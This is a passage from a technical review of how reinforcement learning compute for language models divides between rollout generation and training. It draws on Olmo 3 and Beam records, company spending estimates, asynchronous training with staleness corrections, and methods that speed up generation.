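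In *psRL*, Yu, Mo and colleagues (2026) timed the training of four kinds of agent, including a shopping agent and one that manages an industrial network. Rollouts took 53% to 72% of the time when each complete rollout served as one training example. The researchers were promoting faster updates, so they had no incentive to exaggerate the rollout share. Their range supports the lower and middle figures from the other studies.

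Updates took a larger share of the time when every partial rollout, from the start up to each successive step, became a separate example, because the trainer had to process the same opening text repeatedly. For the shopping agent, update time rose more than fivefold while rollout time stayed almost the same. Across the agents, updates took up to 58% of the time under this and related methods. Much of the extra work was repetition that better software could avoid. In ALFWorld, about 95% of the tokens in the step-by-step examples belonged to openings shared with other examples. For the industrial agent, these sampling methods took 1.8 to 2.5 times as long overall, but step-by-step sampling also reached nearly 1.8 times the final reward, which may justify the extra time.

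## Compute records from whole development projects

Working out how much of an entire project goes to running models requires the developer's own records of machine time, energy or money, because timings of single steps cover only reinforcement learning. The Allen Institute for AI has published very detailed records for Olmo 3. Reflection AI, which develops open-weight models, has described a much larger reinforcement learning campaign in less detail. For some other companies, the best evidence is an estimate based on their finances.

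### How Olmo 3 divided its machines

To train the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team used 20 nodes to generate rollouts and 8 to update the weights, so 71% of the nodes generated rollouts. For the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, the team used 7 nodes to generate rollouts and 2 to update the weights, so the share was 78%. Each node has eight H100 chips.

*Olmo 3* also gives a second pair of ratios, estimating that inference took about 14 times as much compute as training for the smaller model and about 5 times as much for the larger one. These ratios count the training machines only while they were working. The trainer spent 75% of its time waiting for rollouts, so the smaller run's 3.5 generating machines per training machine become 3.5 ÷ 0.25, or 14. The same arithmetic gives 10 for the larger run, twice the published figure, and the energy data give about 7. None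 of these is a ratio of costs, because the team also had to reserve the training machines while they were idle. The team had already cut the trainer to the fewest machines that could hold the model in memory, and did not try to speed it up.

Morrison and colleagues list the machine time and energy of all four final reinforcement learning runs. The percentages in the table are calculated from their figures.

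| Model | Generating GPU-hours | Training GPU-hours | Generation's share of GPU-hours | Generation's share of energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B reasoning | 4,880 | 4,880 | 50% | 73% |
| 7B instruction | 3,305 | 472 | 88% | 96% |
| 32B reasoning | 68,500 | 27,400 | 71% | 88% |
| 32B instruction | 2,853 | 2,853 | 50% | 82% |

The first row doesn't match the 7 and 2 nodes in the technical report. The team trained that model twice, in about 15 days with its early software and in 6 days with a newer version, so the two documents may describe different runs. Even without that row, generation's share of machine time ranges from 50% to 88% within a single project. The share depends heavily on how the team assigns its machines, so one run's split doesn't reliably predict the next run's.

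The larger reasoning model's own post-training, including a short stage of preference tuning, used 98,464 kWh, 87% of it for generation. This was 17 times the 5,659 kWh used to post-train the instruction model of the same size. The reasoning model wrote longer answers and trained for more steps, so its trainer processed 33 times as many tokens. But both models share a base that took 1.5 million kWh to train. With the base included, the final runs behind the reasoning model used about 6% more energy than those behind the instruction model.

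### The whole Olmo 3 project

Morrison and colleagues report that 82.2% of the project's GPU-hours went to development before the final runs, including searches for good settings, dataset comparisons and failed runs. They also break this development compute down by stage.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Share of project | Development's share of the stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 49% | 68.5% |
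| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 30% | 97.5% |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 0.30 million | 4% | 92.9% |
| Preference tuning | 0.07 million | 1% | 97.1% |
| Reinforcement learning: updates | 0.50 million | 6% | 92.9% |
| Reinforcement learning: rollouts | 0.91 million | 11% | 91.3% |
| Total | 8.34 million | 100% | 82.2% |

Reinforcement learning accounted for 17% of total GPU-hours, and rollout generation alone for 11%. In the final runs, reinforcement learning took 8% of GPU-hours and rollouts 5%, compared with 19% and 12% in development. For each GPU-hour in a final reinforcement learning run, the team used about 11 on experiments and failures, compared with about 2 for pretraining. Anyone who looked only at the final runs would therefore underestimate rollouts' share of the research compute.

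According to *Olmo 3*, reinforcement learning experiments took so long and used so much compute that the team couldn't compare all the datasets and algorithms it had in mind. The team tested datasets individually, watching the first 500 to 1,000 steps, and tried new algorithms mainly on maths. It then reused the smaller model's mixture of tasks for the larger one. The records count only the compute the team used, so they don't reflect the experiments it gave up.

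The 11% also omits other inference, mainly the generation of synthetic data. The team used about 4.9 million GPU-hours on Frontier, a US supercomputer with AMD chips, to write training examples and to find tasks that the model already solved too often. Adding these hours to the rollouts would bring inference to 44% of a 13.2-million-hour total, but Morrison and colleagues warn against doing so because each Frontier "GPU" is half of an AMD chip and draws about 200 watts, while an H100 draws about 600 for equivalent work.

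Energy is a better basis for comparison. Judging from the published emissions, data generation used about 2.0 of the project's 12.3 GWh, or 17%. If all rollouts used as much energy per hour as those in the final 32-billion-parameter run, they used another 1.1 GWh, or 9%. On that assumption, the two kinds of inference together account for about a quarter of the project's energy.

A quarter is probably too low, because the accounts have no separate line for evaluation. The Olmo 3 team notes that testing checkpoints takes a larger share of compute in post-training than in pretraining, partly because reasoning models write long answers. In one stage, the team trained four candidate models in parallel for 36 hours, then spent about 12 more hours evaluating, merging and confirming checkpoints. The accounts include those 12 hours in the stage's total instead of counting them as inference.

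### Beam's reinforcement-learning campaign

Reflection AI's Beam is a mixture-of-experts model for coding and agent tasks, with 501 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active for each token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes about four weeks of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,500 Nvidia GB300 GPUs. At the highest configured capacity, 8,576 GPUs (82%) ran inference and 1,920 ran training. As the company resized the trainer, the number of inference GPUs per training GPU varied between 3.9 and 5.4, which puts inference's share between 80% and 84%.

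Generation and training overlapped throughout, with as many as 110,000 rollouts in progress at a time. The median rollout took about 12 minutes, and about 2% took more than an hour. About one training step in five used at least one rollout that had taken over six hours. The inference machines loaded new weights after every update and continued unfinished rollouts, so the average token came from a policy five versions behind the trainer. The system discarded any rollout that missed its deadline, so the GPU-hours include some generation that never reached the trainer.

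During most of the campaign, the model had more uncached input tokens to process than output tokens to generate, even though the cache covered over 94% of the input. Agents resubmit a growing history at every turn, and the system recomputed that history under the new weights after each weight update. Reflection AI cautions that the token counts don't measure how much compute went to processing input and generating output, but they are still a reason not to treat all 8,576 GPUs as if they only decoded.

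The report's summary and infrastructure chapter attribute "over 100 million rollouts" to the four-week campaign, but the post-training chapter counts more than 80 million rollouts in twelve production jobs. The total passes 100 million only if it includes trial runs and a later distillation stage. In that stage, the final model wrote rollouts and learned from the token probabilities of two specialist versions. If all 10,500 GPUs ran for 28 days, they supplied about 7.1 million GPU-hours, or roughly five minutes of GPU time for each of the 80 million rollouts. This includes the trainer's time and any time the machines were idle or recovering from failures.

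Reflection AI's accounts cover the main runs but, unlike Olmo 3's, give no total for development. The company tested every change to the pretraining recipe on a series of smaller models, most of them between 300 million and 6 billion parameters. It also filtered several million reinforcement learning tasks down to nearly one million, partly by how difficult they were for the model. The GPU count for the campaign excludes this earlier work and the sandboxes in which the agents ran their commands, which occupied more than 20 clusters in four regions.

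### Reinforcement learning relative to pretraining

Beam's pretraining used 6,144 GPUs of the same type for 21.9 days, or about 3.2 million GPU-hours. By this calculation, reinforcement learning took about 2.2 times as much machine time as pretraining. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because the calculation treats the highest configured capacity as available for the entire four weeks. But reinforcement learning would have taken less machine time than pretraining only if it had averaged less than half of that capacity.

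Olmo 3's largest reasoning model is at the other extreme. Its final reinforcement learning run took 9% as much machine time as its pretraining.

| | Olmo 3 32B reasoning | Beam |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, GPU-hours | 1.05 million (H100) | about 3.2 million (GB300) |
| Reinforcement learning, GPU-hours | 0.096 million (H100) | about 7.1 million (GB300) |
| Reinforcement learning ÷ pretraining | 0.09 | about 2.2 |
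| Inference's share of reinforcement learning | 71% | about 80% |
| Inference's share of both runs together | 6% | about 55% |

The last row is reinforcement learning's share of the two runs multiplied by inference's share of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's share is 8% for Olmo 3 and 69% for Beam, while inference's share differs much less. Almost all of the gap between 6% and 55% therefore comes from how long and on how many machines each developer chose to run reinforcement learning, and little comes from how efficiently each generated rollouts or how it split its machines.

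It is quite possible that Beam's reinforcement learning took twice the machine time of pretraining and performed fewer operations. Pretraining on 23.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, at 6 operations per active parameter per token. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives a utilization of 21% for steady pretraining, or 18% including the slow periods after restarts. For mid-training, it gives 13.7% with contexts of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. It gives no corresponding figure for reinforcement learning, but the GPUs would have needed an average utilization of about 6% to match pretraining's operations. Olmo 3's generating machines reached about 1% in a benchmark on older chips. Beam's may well have done better, given how much input they processed, but the average across reinforcement learning could still have been below 6%.

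Counting compute from the whole project also changes the ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining. Across all of Olmo 3, including experiments, reinforcement learning used 35% as many GPU-hours as pretraining, about four times the ratio in the final runs of the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Beam's ratio could rise or fall, depending on how the company divided its development compute between the two stages.

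### What company spending adds

Many developers publish only a total cost for training a model, or nothing at all. DeepSeek, for example, estimated the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million by pricing the GPU-hours at market rates. The Olmo 3 team similarly estimates $2.75 million for its first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, based on 56 days on 1,024 H100s at $2 per GPU-hour. At the same price, the full project, which produced several models and used 8.34 million GPU-hours, would cost $16.7 million.

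*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates this gap for commercial developers by comparing what three companies spent on research compute with the likely cost of their final runs. MiniMax and Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, disclosed their spending when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. The figures for the third company, OpenAI, are an earlier Epoch AI estimate for 2024.

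- OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute, of which final runs took 9.6%.
- Z.ai spent $216 million, of which final runs took 12.3%.
- MiniMax spent $141 million, of which final runs took 22.6%.

For the two Chinese companies, the uncertain figure is the cost of the final runs. Denain and Wu estimate the training operations for each released model, divide by an assumed utilization and multiply by an assumed price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour. MiniMax's result depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though this is a lower bound because the total still includes the research behind those models.

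The utilization assumed for reinforcement learning is another weak point. The main text assumes 5% to 20%, because reinforcement learning is heavy on inference, but the appendix gives 1% to 10%. The cost of a given number of operations is inversely proportional to utilization, so the lower range would make any reinforcement learning in the final runs considerably more expensive. The broad conclusion would probably still hold, since the cost of the final runs would have to more than double at MiniMax, and more than quadruple at the other two, to reach half of the total.

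The remaining 77% to 90% includes spending on trial runs and unreleased models, and the companies don't say how much went to each use, so it can't all be counted as inference. The final runs can also include rollouts. Olmo 3 is the only one of these cases where we can separate both final runs from other development and rollouts from other compute, and there rollouts took only 12% of development GPU-hours.

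### Is the share rising?

These records include one direct comparison over time of the share of compute used for development. Morrison and other colleagues found that this share was about 50% in earlier work on models of up to 13 billion parameters, and it was 82.2% for Olmo 3. The earlier project concentrated on pretraining, while Olmo 3 had at least six stages, each with its own settings to tune. Morrison and colleagues attribute the increase to these added stages.

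Reinforcement learning explains very little of the rise in development's share from 50% to 82%. Excluding it, development still takes 80.2% of the remaining Olmo 3 GPU-hours. Mid-training and data mixing matter more, and without them the share would be 75.7%. Even pretraining had a development share of 68.5%, well above the earlier 50%. The rise is therefore good evidence that this developer experimented more per final run, but it provides almost no evidence that inference took a growing share.

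Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning is growing, most clearly within Olmo 3. The final runs for the first 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 5 days. After releasing it, the team continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs because the scores were still improving, and released the result as Olmo 3.1. Most of those GPUs generated rollouts, so the extension also raised inference's share of that model's training compute. In the same project, however, newer software shortened the 7-billion-parameter run from 15 days to 6 with similar results.

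The ratio of reinforcement learning to pretraining was 0.09 for Olmo 3 in late 2025 and about 2.2 for Beam in late 2026. The two organisations had different budgets and aims, so this comparison can't establish a trend. A nonprofit that wanted to release every stage of a general model had less reason to spend heavily on rollouts than a company building an agent. Reflection AI believes its campaign was among the largest by any open developer, so it is also a poor guide to what is typical. Beam does show that rollouts can now take more machine time than all of a large model's pretraining.

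Developers have a reason to keep adding reinforcement learning compute. Reflection AI found that scores kept improving as it added more, with no sign of levelling off. On a set of software engineering tasks, the model solved 35% after 79% of the campaign and 41% at the end, although the company had also introduced harder training tasks in between. Morrison and colleagues expect reinforcement learning's share to grow as models reason for longer and use more tools. Olmo 3's accounts are not enough to test this forecast, because they cover only one project.

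Inference's share of reinforcement learning compute shows no clear change from Olmo 3 to Beam. The share ranged from 50% to 88% across Olmo 3's four final runs, and Beam's was 80% to 84%.

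## Experiments that overlap generation with training

Asynchronous designs reduce the waiting in synchronous training by running generation and training at the same time. Training then uses rollouts from older versions of the policy. Overlap shortens each step, but it makes an experiment cheaper only if the older rollouts don't slow learning enough to cancel the time saved.

### What happens to one long rollout

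Suppose 63 of the 64 rollouts in a batch take ten minutes, the other takes two hours, and each weight update takes ten minutes. The two rollout times come from slides on *AReaL*, an asynchronous training system, and the other numbers are illustrative.

In a synchronous system, 63 rollouts finish at minute 10, and their machines wait until minute 120. The trainer then updates the weights until minute 130, and the next batch starts only after the update finishes.

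A system that runs one step behind starts generating the second batch at minute 120, while the trainer is still working on the first, so the second batch comes from weights that are one update old by the time the trainer uses it. This saves ten minutes per step, but the 110-minute wait remains because every batch still has to finish as a whole.

A fully asynchronous system gives generation and training separate pools of machines and drops the fixed batch. The generating machines start a new rollout whenever one ends, and the trainer updates whenever any 64 have finished. With one spare rollout in progress, the first update can start at minute 10 and the next ones can follow every ten minutes. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, built such a system and gave three-quarters of the machines to generation. They limit how far generation can run ahead with the rule

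⌊(N − 1) ÷ B⌋ ≤ i + η,

where N is the number of rollouts started so far, B the batch size, i the current version of the policy and η the largest staleness allowed. Setting η to 0 makes the system synchronous again.

The first new weights are ready at minute 20, with 100 minutes of the long rollout left. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) pauses generation briefly, loads the new weights and continues the same rollout from the next token. By minute 120 the trainer has made 11 updates, so the rollout's first tokens come from a policy 11 versions old and its last tokens from a recent one. AReaL also interrupts rollouts, but it discards the KV cache and recomputes it with the new weights. Chen and colleagues note that PipelineRL keeps the cache, which avoids the recomputation but means the model generates new tokens using vectors computed with older weights. In AReaL's tests,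 interrupting rollouts raised generation throughput by 12% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17% for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with waiting for the longest rollout before loading new weights.

Partial rollouts have a similar effect, although generation and training still take turns. For Kimi k1.5, Moonshot AI cut long answers into segments and generated them over several training steps. APRIL, a method from Zhou and colleagues, starts more rollouts than the batch needs, stops when enough have finished and saves the rest. In their tests, it started 512 rollouts, stopped once 256 had finished and resumed the unfinished ones first in the next step. About 40% of the tokens in a typical later batch came from an earlier policy. No rollout spanned more than five policy versions, but the two-hour rollout in the example would span twelve.

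Resuming is harder for agents, because their environments have to persist through the pause too. When Chen and colleagues trained a coding agent this way, a resumed rollout continued in a repository containing half-finished edits by an older policy. They suspect this contributed to the run's low success rate.

*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the long rollout on its original weights. A few machines run the old version until that rollout finishes, while the others move on to newer ones. Each rollout then comes from a single policy and its cache stays valid, so the system can move the rollout to another machine without reprocessing its text. Capping the number of live versions limits staleness, but it can force the system to wait again. With a cap of four, the system could not load version 4, ready at minute 50, until the long rollout finished at minute 120.

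### Staleness and the importance ratio

Staleness is the number of weight updates between the version that wrote a token and the version the trainer is updating. If version 5 wrote a rollout and the trainer uses it to update version 8, its staleness is 3. When new weights arrive mid-rollout, each token has its own staleness. Piché and colleagues give the maximum as

generation time of the longest rollout ÷ time per update, rounded up.

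Longer rollouts therefore increase staleness, and so does a faster trainer.

The trainer corrects for staleness with the importance ratio, which is a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old one. Suppose the old policy chose a token 20% of the time and the current policy would choose it 50% of the time. The ratio is 2.5, so the trainer multiplies the weight of each appearance of the token by 2.5. If choosing the token earns a reward of 1 and any alternative earns 0, the old rollouts average 0.2 without the correction. With it, they average 0.2 × 2.5 = 0.5, which is the expected reward under the current policy.

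The correction makes the estimate noisier, because it rests on a few samples with large weights. In this example each sample contributes either 2.5 or 0, with a variance of 1.0, compared with 0.25 for samples from the current policy. Truncating the ratio at 2 lowers the variance to 0.64, but the average falls to 0.4, which is wrong by 0.1 however many samples the trainer collects. The expected squared error with n samples is the squared bias plus the variance divided by n:

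| Samples | Full ratio | Ratio truncated at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.100 | 0.074 |
| 36 | 0.028 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 0.016 |

Truncation helps when samples are few but hurts when they are plentiful. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that truncation limits between 2 and 10 generally worked well in *LlamaRL*, a system from Meta, and Piché and colleagues used 5. Without correction, Meta's 8- and 70-billion-parameter models sometimes became unstable on more complex data mixtures.

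PPO's clipping has a different purpose. It stops an update from pushing a token's probability any further once the ratio has left a narrow band around 1. If the rollout is stale, that band is centred on an old and probably worse policy, which holds the current policy back. Fu and colleagues therefore use one ratio to correct for the rollout's age and centre the band on the policy as it stood just before the update. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with each version and tested it on problems from the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition:

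| Maximum staleness | Standard PPO | Separate correction and band |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (synchronous) | 42.0 | n/a |
| 1 | 41.8 | 42.1 |
| 4 | 23.3 | 42.2 |
| 8 | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| 16 | 35.8 | 38.7 |
| Unlimited | 34.0 | 36.9 |

Each score comes from a single training run. Standard PPO did worse at a staleness limit of 4 than at 8, so chance affected some of the scores. The modified version still scored much higher at every limit of 4 or more except the last two, where it led by about three points.

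Correcting a token's ratio doesn't correct its advantage, which depends on what happened after the token. In a stale rollout, an older policy generated that continuation. Suppose the old policy took a good first step and then made an arithmetic mistake that the current policy would avoid. The first step would still get a low advantage, whatever its own ratio. *COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem advantage staleness. It keeps PPO's critic and weights each later contribution to the advantage by a separate clipped ratio. The method beat the strongest other asynchronous method by about 2.0 points on maths with tools and 2.8 on search tasks, and the gains persisted at a staleness of 64 versions. These results don't show that such a lag is harmless, but they do show that whether stale data is usable depends on the correction as well as on the data's age.

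### How staleness affects learning

*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) compares training runs of Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, that differed only in the maximum staleness allowed for rollouts. Over the first 400 steps, larger limits slowed learning, and a limit of 8 slowed it most. The comparison is per step, so it doesn't count the time saved by overlapping generation with training.

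Other experiments found less harm. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that PipelineRL performed equally well with a maximum staleness of 4 or 8, and that it reached a higher final level than a system that alternates between generating a large batch and making several updates on it. The paper attributes this to PipelineRL passing on new weights and finished rollouts immediately, which keeps most of its data close to the current policy. Two systems with the same maximum staleness can therefore train on quite different data. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a run that learns more slowly at first may still reach the same final score.

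Some of the lag serves no purpose. Li, Ling and colleagues split staleness into the part that builds up while the model writes a rollout and the part that builds up while the finished rollout waits for the trainer. Suppose version 5 of the model writes a rollout, the trainer has reached version 8 when the rollout is finished, and the trainer uses it at version 12. The first part is then 3 versions and the second is 4. When generation outpaces training, finished rollouts pile up and wait longer, which increases the second part without making the trainer any faster.

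The PACE method discards finished rollouts when the pool exceeds a target size. With 1,000 in the pool and a target of 800, the goal is to discard 20%. PACE selects rollouts that have waited longest or whose text the current policy would be least likely to reproduce, since discarding by age alone would remove too many long answers to hard problems. It matched the performance of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time, despite the discarded rollouts. The experiments kept the split between generating and training machines fixed. Moving some machines from generation to training would also shrink the surplus and waste fewer tokens.

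Discarding unfinished rollouts is riskier. Hu, Liu and colleagues object that it removes the longest answers, which often contain the most useful reasoning, and skews the group averages that GRPO uses to compute advantages. This bias could have affected the coding run in which Chen and colleagues discarded the 60% of rollouts that were unfinished or had failed.

He, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training*, derive how lag affects convergence. They bound the average squared gradient, which approaches zero as the policy reaches a point where small changes no longer improve it. In simplified form, with constants a, b and c, the bound after N updates is

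a ÷ (step size × N) + b × step size × second moment + c × squared bias.

The second moment is the average squared size of the estimated update, and very large importance ratios inflate it. The inflation is worst when the ratio covers a whole rollout, because it is then the product of all the token ratios. If each of 1,000 tokens has become 1% more likely, the product is about 21,000. Clipping limits the second moment at any lag, but a longer lag pushes more ratios past the clipping threshold, so clipping changes more of them and adds more bias. Once ratios are clipped, lag affects the bound only through this bias.

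He, Jin and colleagues reduce the bias by limiting the average ratio of a group instead of each ratio. For example, if four rollouts have ratios of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 2.8 and the limit is 1.2, a limit on each rollout would reduce the last ratio, but the group rule changes nothing because the average is 1.0. If the average were 2.4, the group rule would halve all four ratios. The expected ratio is 1, so the average of a larger group stays closer to 1 and the rule changes the ratios less often.

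The result is an upper bound under particular assumptions, so it can't predict how many GPU-hours a given lag will add. It assumes that a single model version generates all the rollouts in a group, so it doesn't cover systems that load new weights mid-rollout. It also doesn't cover systems that enforce a maximum staleness, such as AReaL. Its remedy is to use larger groups, which require more rollouts and take longer to complete.

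### Training agents on single rollouts

GRPO is poorly suited to asynchronous training because it can't compute an advantage until the whole group has finished. Seven rollouts may be ready after ten minutes, but if the eighth takes two hours, the first seven grow stale in the meantime. If 5% of rollouts are very slow and their lengths are independent, 34% of groups of eight contain at least one slow rollout, as do 56% of groups of sixteen. The problem is worse with agents, because the number of turns and the speed of their tools both vary. In some settings, such as learning from live use, each task can be attempted only once, so there is no group to compare.

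In *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) use one rollout per task, so each rollout can go to the trainer as soon as it ends. Because they have no group average, they need a value model to predict scores, as in PPO. A poor prediction would distort every advantage, so they pretrain the value model on a large amount of data, update it twice for each policy update and freeze its attention layers, where most of the instability arose. They also leave text from the environment out of the advantage calculation, because the agent didn't choose it.

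Their method, SAO, ignores any token whose importance ratio falls outside a fixed interval, 0.7 to 6.0 in the maths runs. It takes the old probability directly from the generating software's log, which saves a forward pass through an older model. They compared batches of 128 single rollouts with batches of 16 tasks and 8 rollouts each, using a model with 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active:

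| Method | AIME 2025 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 84.2% | n/a |
| GRPO, ignoring tokens with extreme ratios | 93.5% | 27.0% |
| SAO | 97.3% | 29.8% |

Standard GRPO collapsed after about 160 steps, and its score is the last one measured before that. On the maths problems, most of the improvement over standard GRPO comes from ignoring extreme ratios, and less comes from switching to single rollouts with a value model. The batches had the same number of rollouts, but SAO also trained a second network, so its better scores don't show that it uses less machine time. It does avoid wasting rollouts on groups with identical scores. The developer Z.ai used SAO to train the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.2, so the method works at large scale.

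### How much overlap can save

Running two phases at once saves no time if the machines were already fully busy. Suppose 16 machines spend 100 seconds generating and then 60 seconds updating, so a step takes 160 seconds. If ten machines generate while six update, and each works as efficiently as before, generation takes 16 × 100 ÷ 10 = 160 seconds and updating takes 16 × 60 ÷ 6 = 160 seconds, so the step still takes 160 seconds. The formulas in *LlamaRL* give the same result when the sequential and overlapped designs split the model the same way and use the same batch sizes.

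Any saving from overlap has to come from idle time. If the machines in the example were idle for 40 of the 100 seconds of generation, the step could shrink to 120 seconds. In general, the largest possible speed-up is

1 ÷ (1 − idle share of machine time).

The idle share should include unused capacity on nearly empty machines, because asynchronous systems fill it with new rollouts. The last column below shows how much idle time, according to the formula, would explain each measured gain if overlap were the only cause.

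| Study | What improved | Baseline | Gain | Idle share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues, 1.5B model | Total training time | AReaL run synchronously | 2.77× | 64% |
| Fu and colleagues, 32B model | Total training time | AReaL run synchronously | 1.64× | 39% |
| Piché and colleagues, 7B model | Time to equal reward | Alternating phases, partly simulated | about 2× | 50% |
| Hu, Liu and colleagues | Training throughput | Synchronous training | up to 2.12× | 53% |
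| Hu, Zhou and colleagues | Time per step | Synchronous PPO | 1.7× | 41% |
| Wu and colleagues, 405B model | Time per step | Synchronous, shared machines | 10.7× | 91% |
| Zhou and colleagues, 4B and 8B models | Rollout throughput | Synchronous rollouts | 1.225× | 18% of rollout time |

An idle share of 40% to 60% is believable for a synchronous system with many machines and very uneven rollouts. AReaL's largest speedup, from 41.0 hours to 14.8 with nearly the same final score, came from training a very small model on 128 GPUs, where each GPU would have had few rollouts to process. In that test, AReaL was 2.3 times as fast as verl, a widely used synchronous framework that needed an estimated 33.6 hours. For the 32-billion-parameter model on 384 GPUs, it was only 1.5 times as fast as verl.

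Most of LlamaRL's 10.7-fold speedup over its synchronous baseline must have causes other than the overlap between generation and training. The baseline split the 405-billion-parameter model over groups of 64 GPUs and took 635.8 seconds per step. With separate pools for generation and training, a step took 240.8 seconds in groups of 32 and 100.5 seconds in groups of 16. Using 8-bit numbers and groups of eight for generation reduced it to 59.5 seconds. All three of these configurations overlapped generation with training, so the fourfold improvement from 240.8 to 59.5 seconds came from smaller groups, more rollouts in parallel and less precise numbers. Wu and colleagues mainly credit the freedom to split the model differently for each phase, which separate pools allow because the generating machines no longer have to hold the trainer's data.

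APRIL's 22.5% speedup is an average over 12 combinations of model, dataset and algorithm, and covers only the rollout phase. The speedup was 24% to 50% with GRPO but only 9% to 14% with DAPO. If rollouts take 70% of a step, making them 22.5% faster makes the whole step about 15% faster. DORA sped up the rollout phase by up to 8.2 times, far more than it raised overall throughput. A long rollout in DORA still takes as long and uses as many tokens, but the trainer no longer waits for it.

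The possible speedup is smaller when engines spend less time idle. In two of the TAILROLL runs, the average engine spent 19% and 31% of step time waiting. Recovering all of that time would make the steps 1.23 and 1.45 times as fast, plus any gain from fuller batches. Slower learning reduces the benefit. If steps become 1.7 times as fast but the policy needs 20% more of them to reach the same quality, the run finishes only 1.42 times as fast.

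Overlap doesn't remove all idle time, because the generation and training pools rarely work at the same rate. In an asynchronous run with GLM-5, Chen and colleagues gave each pool 128 GPUs. The trainer could process rollouts five times as fast as useful ones arrived, and it was idle 74% of the time, which left 37% of total GPU time unused. Moving GPUs from training to generation would have helped, as long as the trainer still had enough memory.

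Overlap doesn't reduce the number of generated tokens, and it increases that number when the system discards rollouts or the policy needs more steps. It can still lower generation's share of machine time. In the example with 16 machines, removing the idle time would cut generation from 100 of 160 seconds to the equivalent of 60 of 120, lowering its share from 63% to 50%. Any further saving has to come from generating tokens faster or needing fewer of them.

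## Experiments that make generation faster

Reinforcement learning teams can borrow the methods that chatbot companies use to generate tokens quickly, but how well a method carries over depends on how rollouts differ from user requests. The survey by Gholipour and colleagues describes these differences. A trainer has its whole batch of tasks at the start of a step and can order or split them freely, whereas a chatbot service can't know which requests will come next. A synchronous trainer only needs the batch to finish early, so it can delay some rollouts to speed up others, while a chatbot service must answer each user promptly. Trainers also return to the same tasks on later passes through the dataset, so they can use old answers and their lengths to guide new ones.

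Methods that speed up generation for users are harder to apply to training rollouts, because the weights keep changing and caches and helper models fitted to the old weights go out of date. Rollouts also become training data, so a method that favours short answers or gives the wrong probabilities for the policy's tokens changes what the model learns, though a user may not notice the difference in an answer.

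### Keeping the slots full

An inference engine decodes many rollouts at once, each in its own slot. With static batching, it fills the slots and waits for every rollout to finish before loading the next set. With continuous batching, it starts the next waiting rollout as soon as a slot is free. For example, an engine with two slots might have to generate four rollouts of 10,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 4,000 tokens. Static batching needs 10,000 decoding steps for the first pair and 4,000 for the second, or 14,000 in total. Continuous batching needs only 10,000, because one slot generates the three shorter rollouts while the other generates the long one.

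The figure of up to 54% for the waste that *Olmo 3* avoided comes from counting slots in this way, not from a timed comparison. If every slot always ran at the same speed, filling them all would make generation 2.2 times as fast. In practice, the remaining rollouts speed up as others in the batch finish, so an empty slot wastes less than a full slot's worth of work. In the TAILROLL study, Gholipour and colleagues found that a rollout decoding alone ran about twice as fast as one in a batch of 256.

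Continuous batching helps only while tasks are waiting, and in synchronous training the queue empties near the end of each step. Developers therefore often combine it with asynchronous training, as Prime Intellect did for *INTELLECT-3* (2025). Piché and colleagues note that an engine can rebuild its outdated caches quickly after each weight update, but that rebuilding them still lowers throughput.

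*MiMo* (2025), a report from the electronics company Xiaomi, attributes a 2.29× training speedup to an engine that combines continuous rollouts, immediate scoring and early termination. The figure is for all three changes together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Grouping rollouts by length

A batch of answers of similar length leaves little idle time. RollPacker and SortedRL both take the rollouts that finish first, although the survey describes them as grouping rollouts by predicted length.

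For a step that requires 128 tasks with 8 rollouts each, RollPacker, from Gao and colleagues, starts 160 tasks with 10 rollouts each. It keeps the first 8 rollouts for each of the first 128 tasks to finish and puts the other 32 tasks in a queue. After four of these short rounds, the queue holds 128 tasks, and RollPacker runs them in a long round with no extra tasks or rollouts, so only about one step in five has to wait for the longest answers. The table shows the speedup over verl as Gao and colleagues added components.

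| Model and token limit | Length grouping alone | With faster scoring | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, 8,000 | 1.30× | 2.01× | 2.03× |
| 14B, 16,000 | 1.48× | 1.99× | 2.22× |
| 32B, 32,000 | 2.21× | 2.48× | 2.56× |

Length grouping helps more as answers get longer. For the smallest model, most of the gain came from scoring rollouts while others were still running and from stopping slow test programs early. RollPacker also helps when training runs one step behind generation, where it was 1.71 times as fast as verl.

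Gao and colleagues' method discards the two slowest of the ten answers to each kept task before training, so it favours short answers. They argue that the method only reorders the data because every task is eventually used, but this is true only of the tasks, since the discarded answers never reach the trainer. Validation scores still stayed close to verl's over about 80 steps.

SortedRL, from Zhang and colleagues, loads several batches of tasks together and updates the weights whenever enough rollouts have finished. It admits no new tasks until it has used all the loaded ones, so short rollouts reach the trainer first and long ones last. When Zhang and colleagues removed this rule and kept training on whichever rollouts finished first, the model's score on logic puzzles stalled below 1 point, while the full method passed 2.

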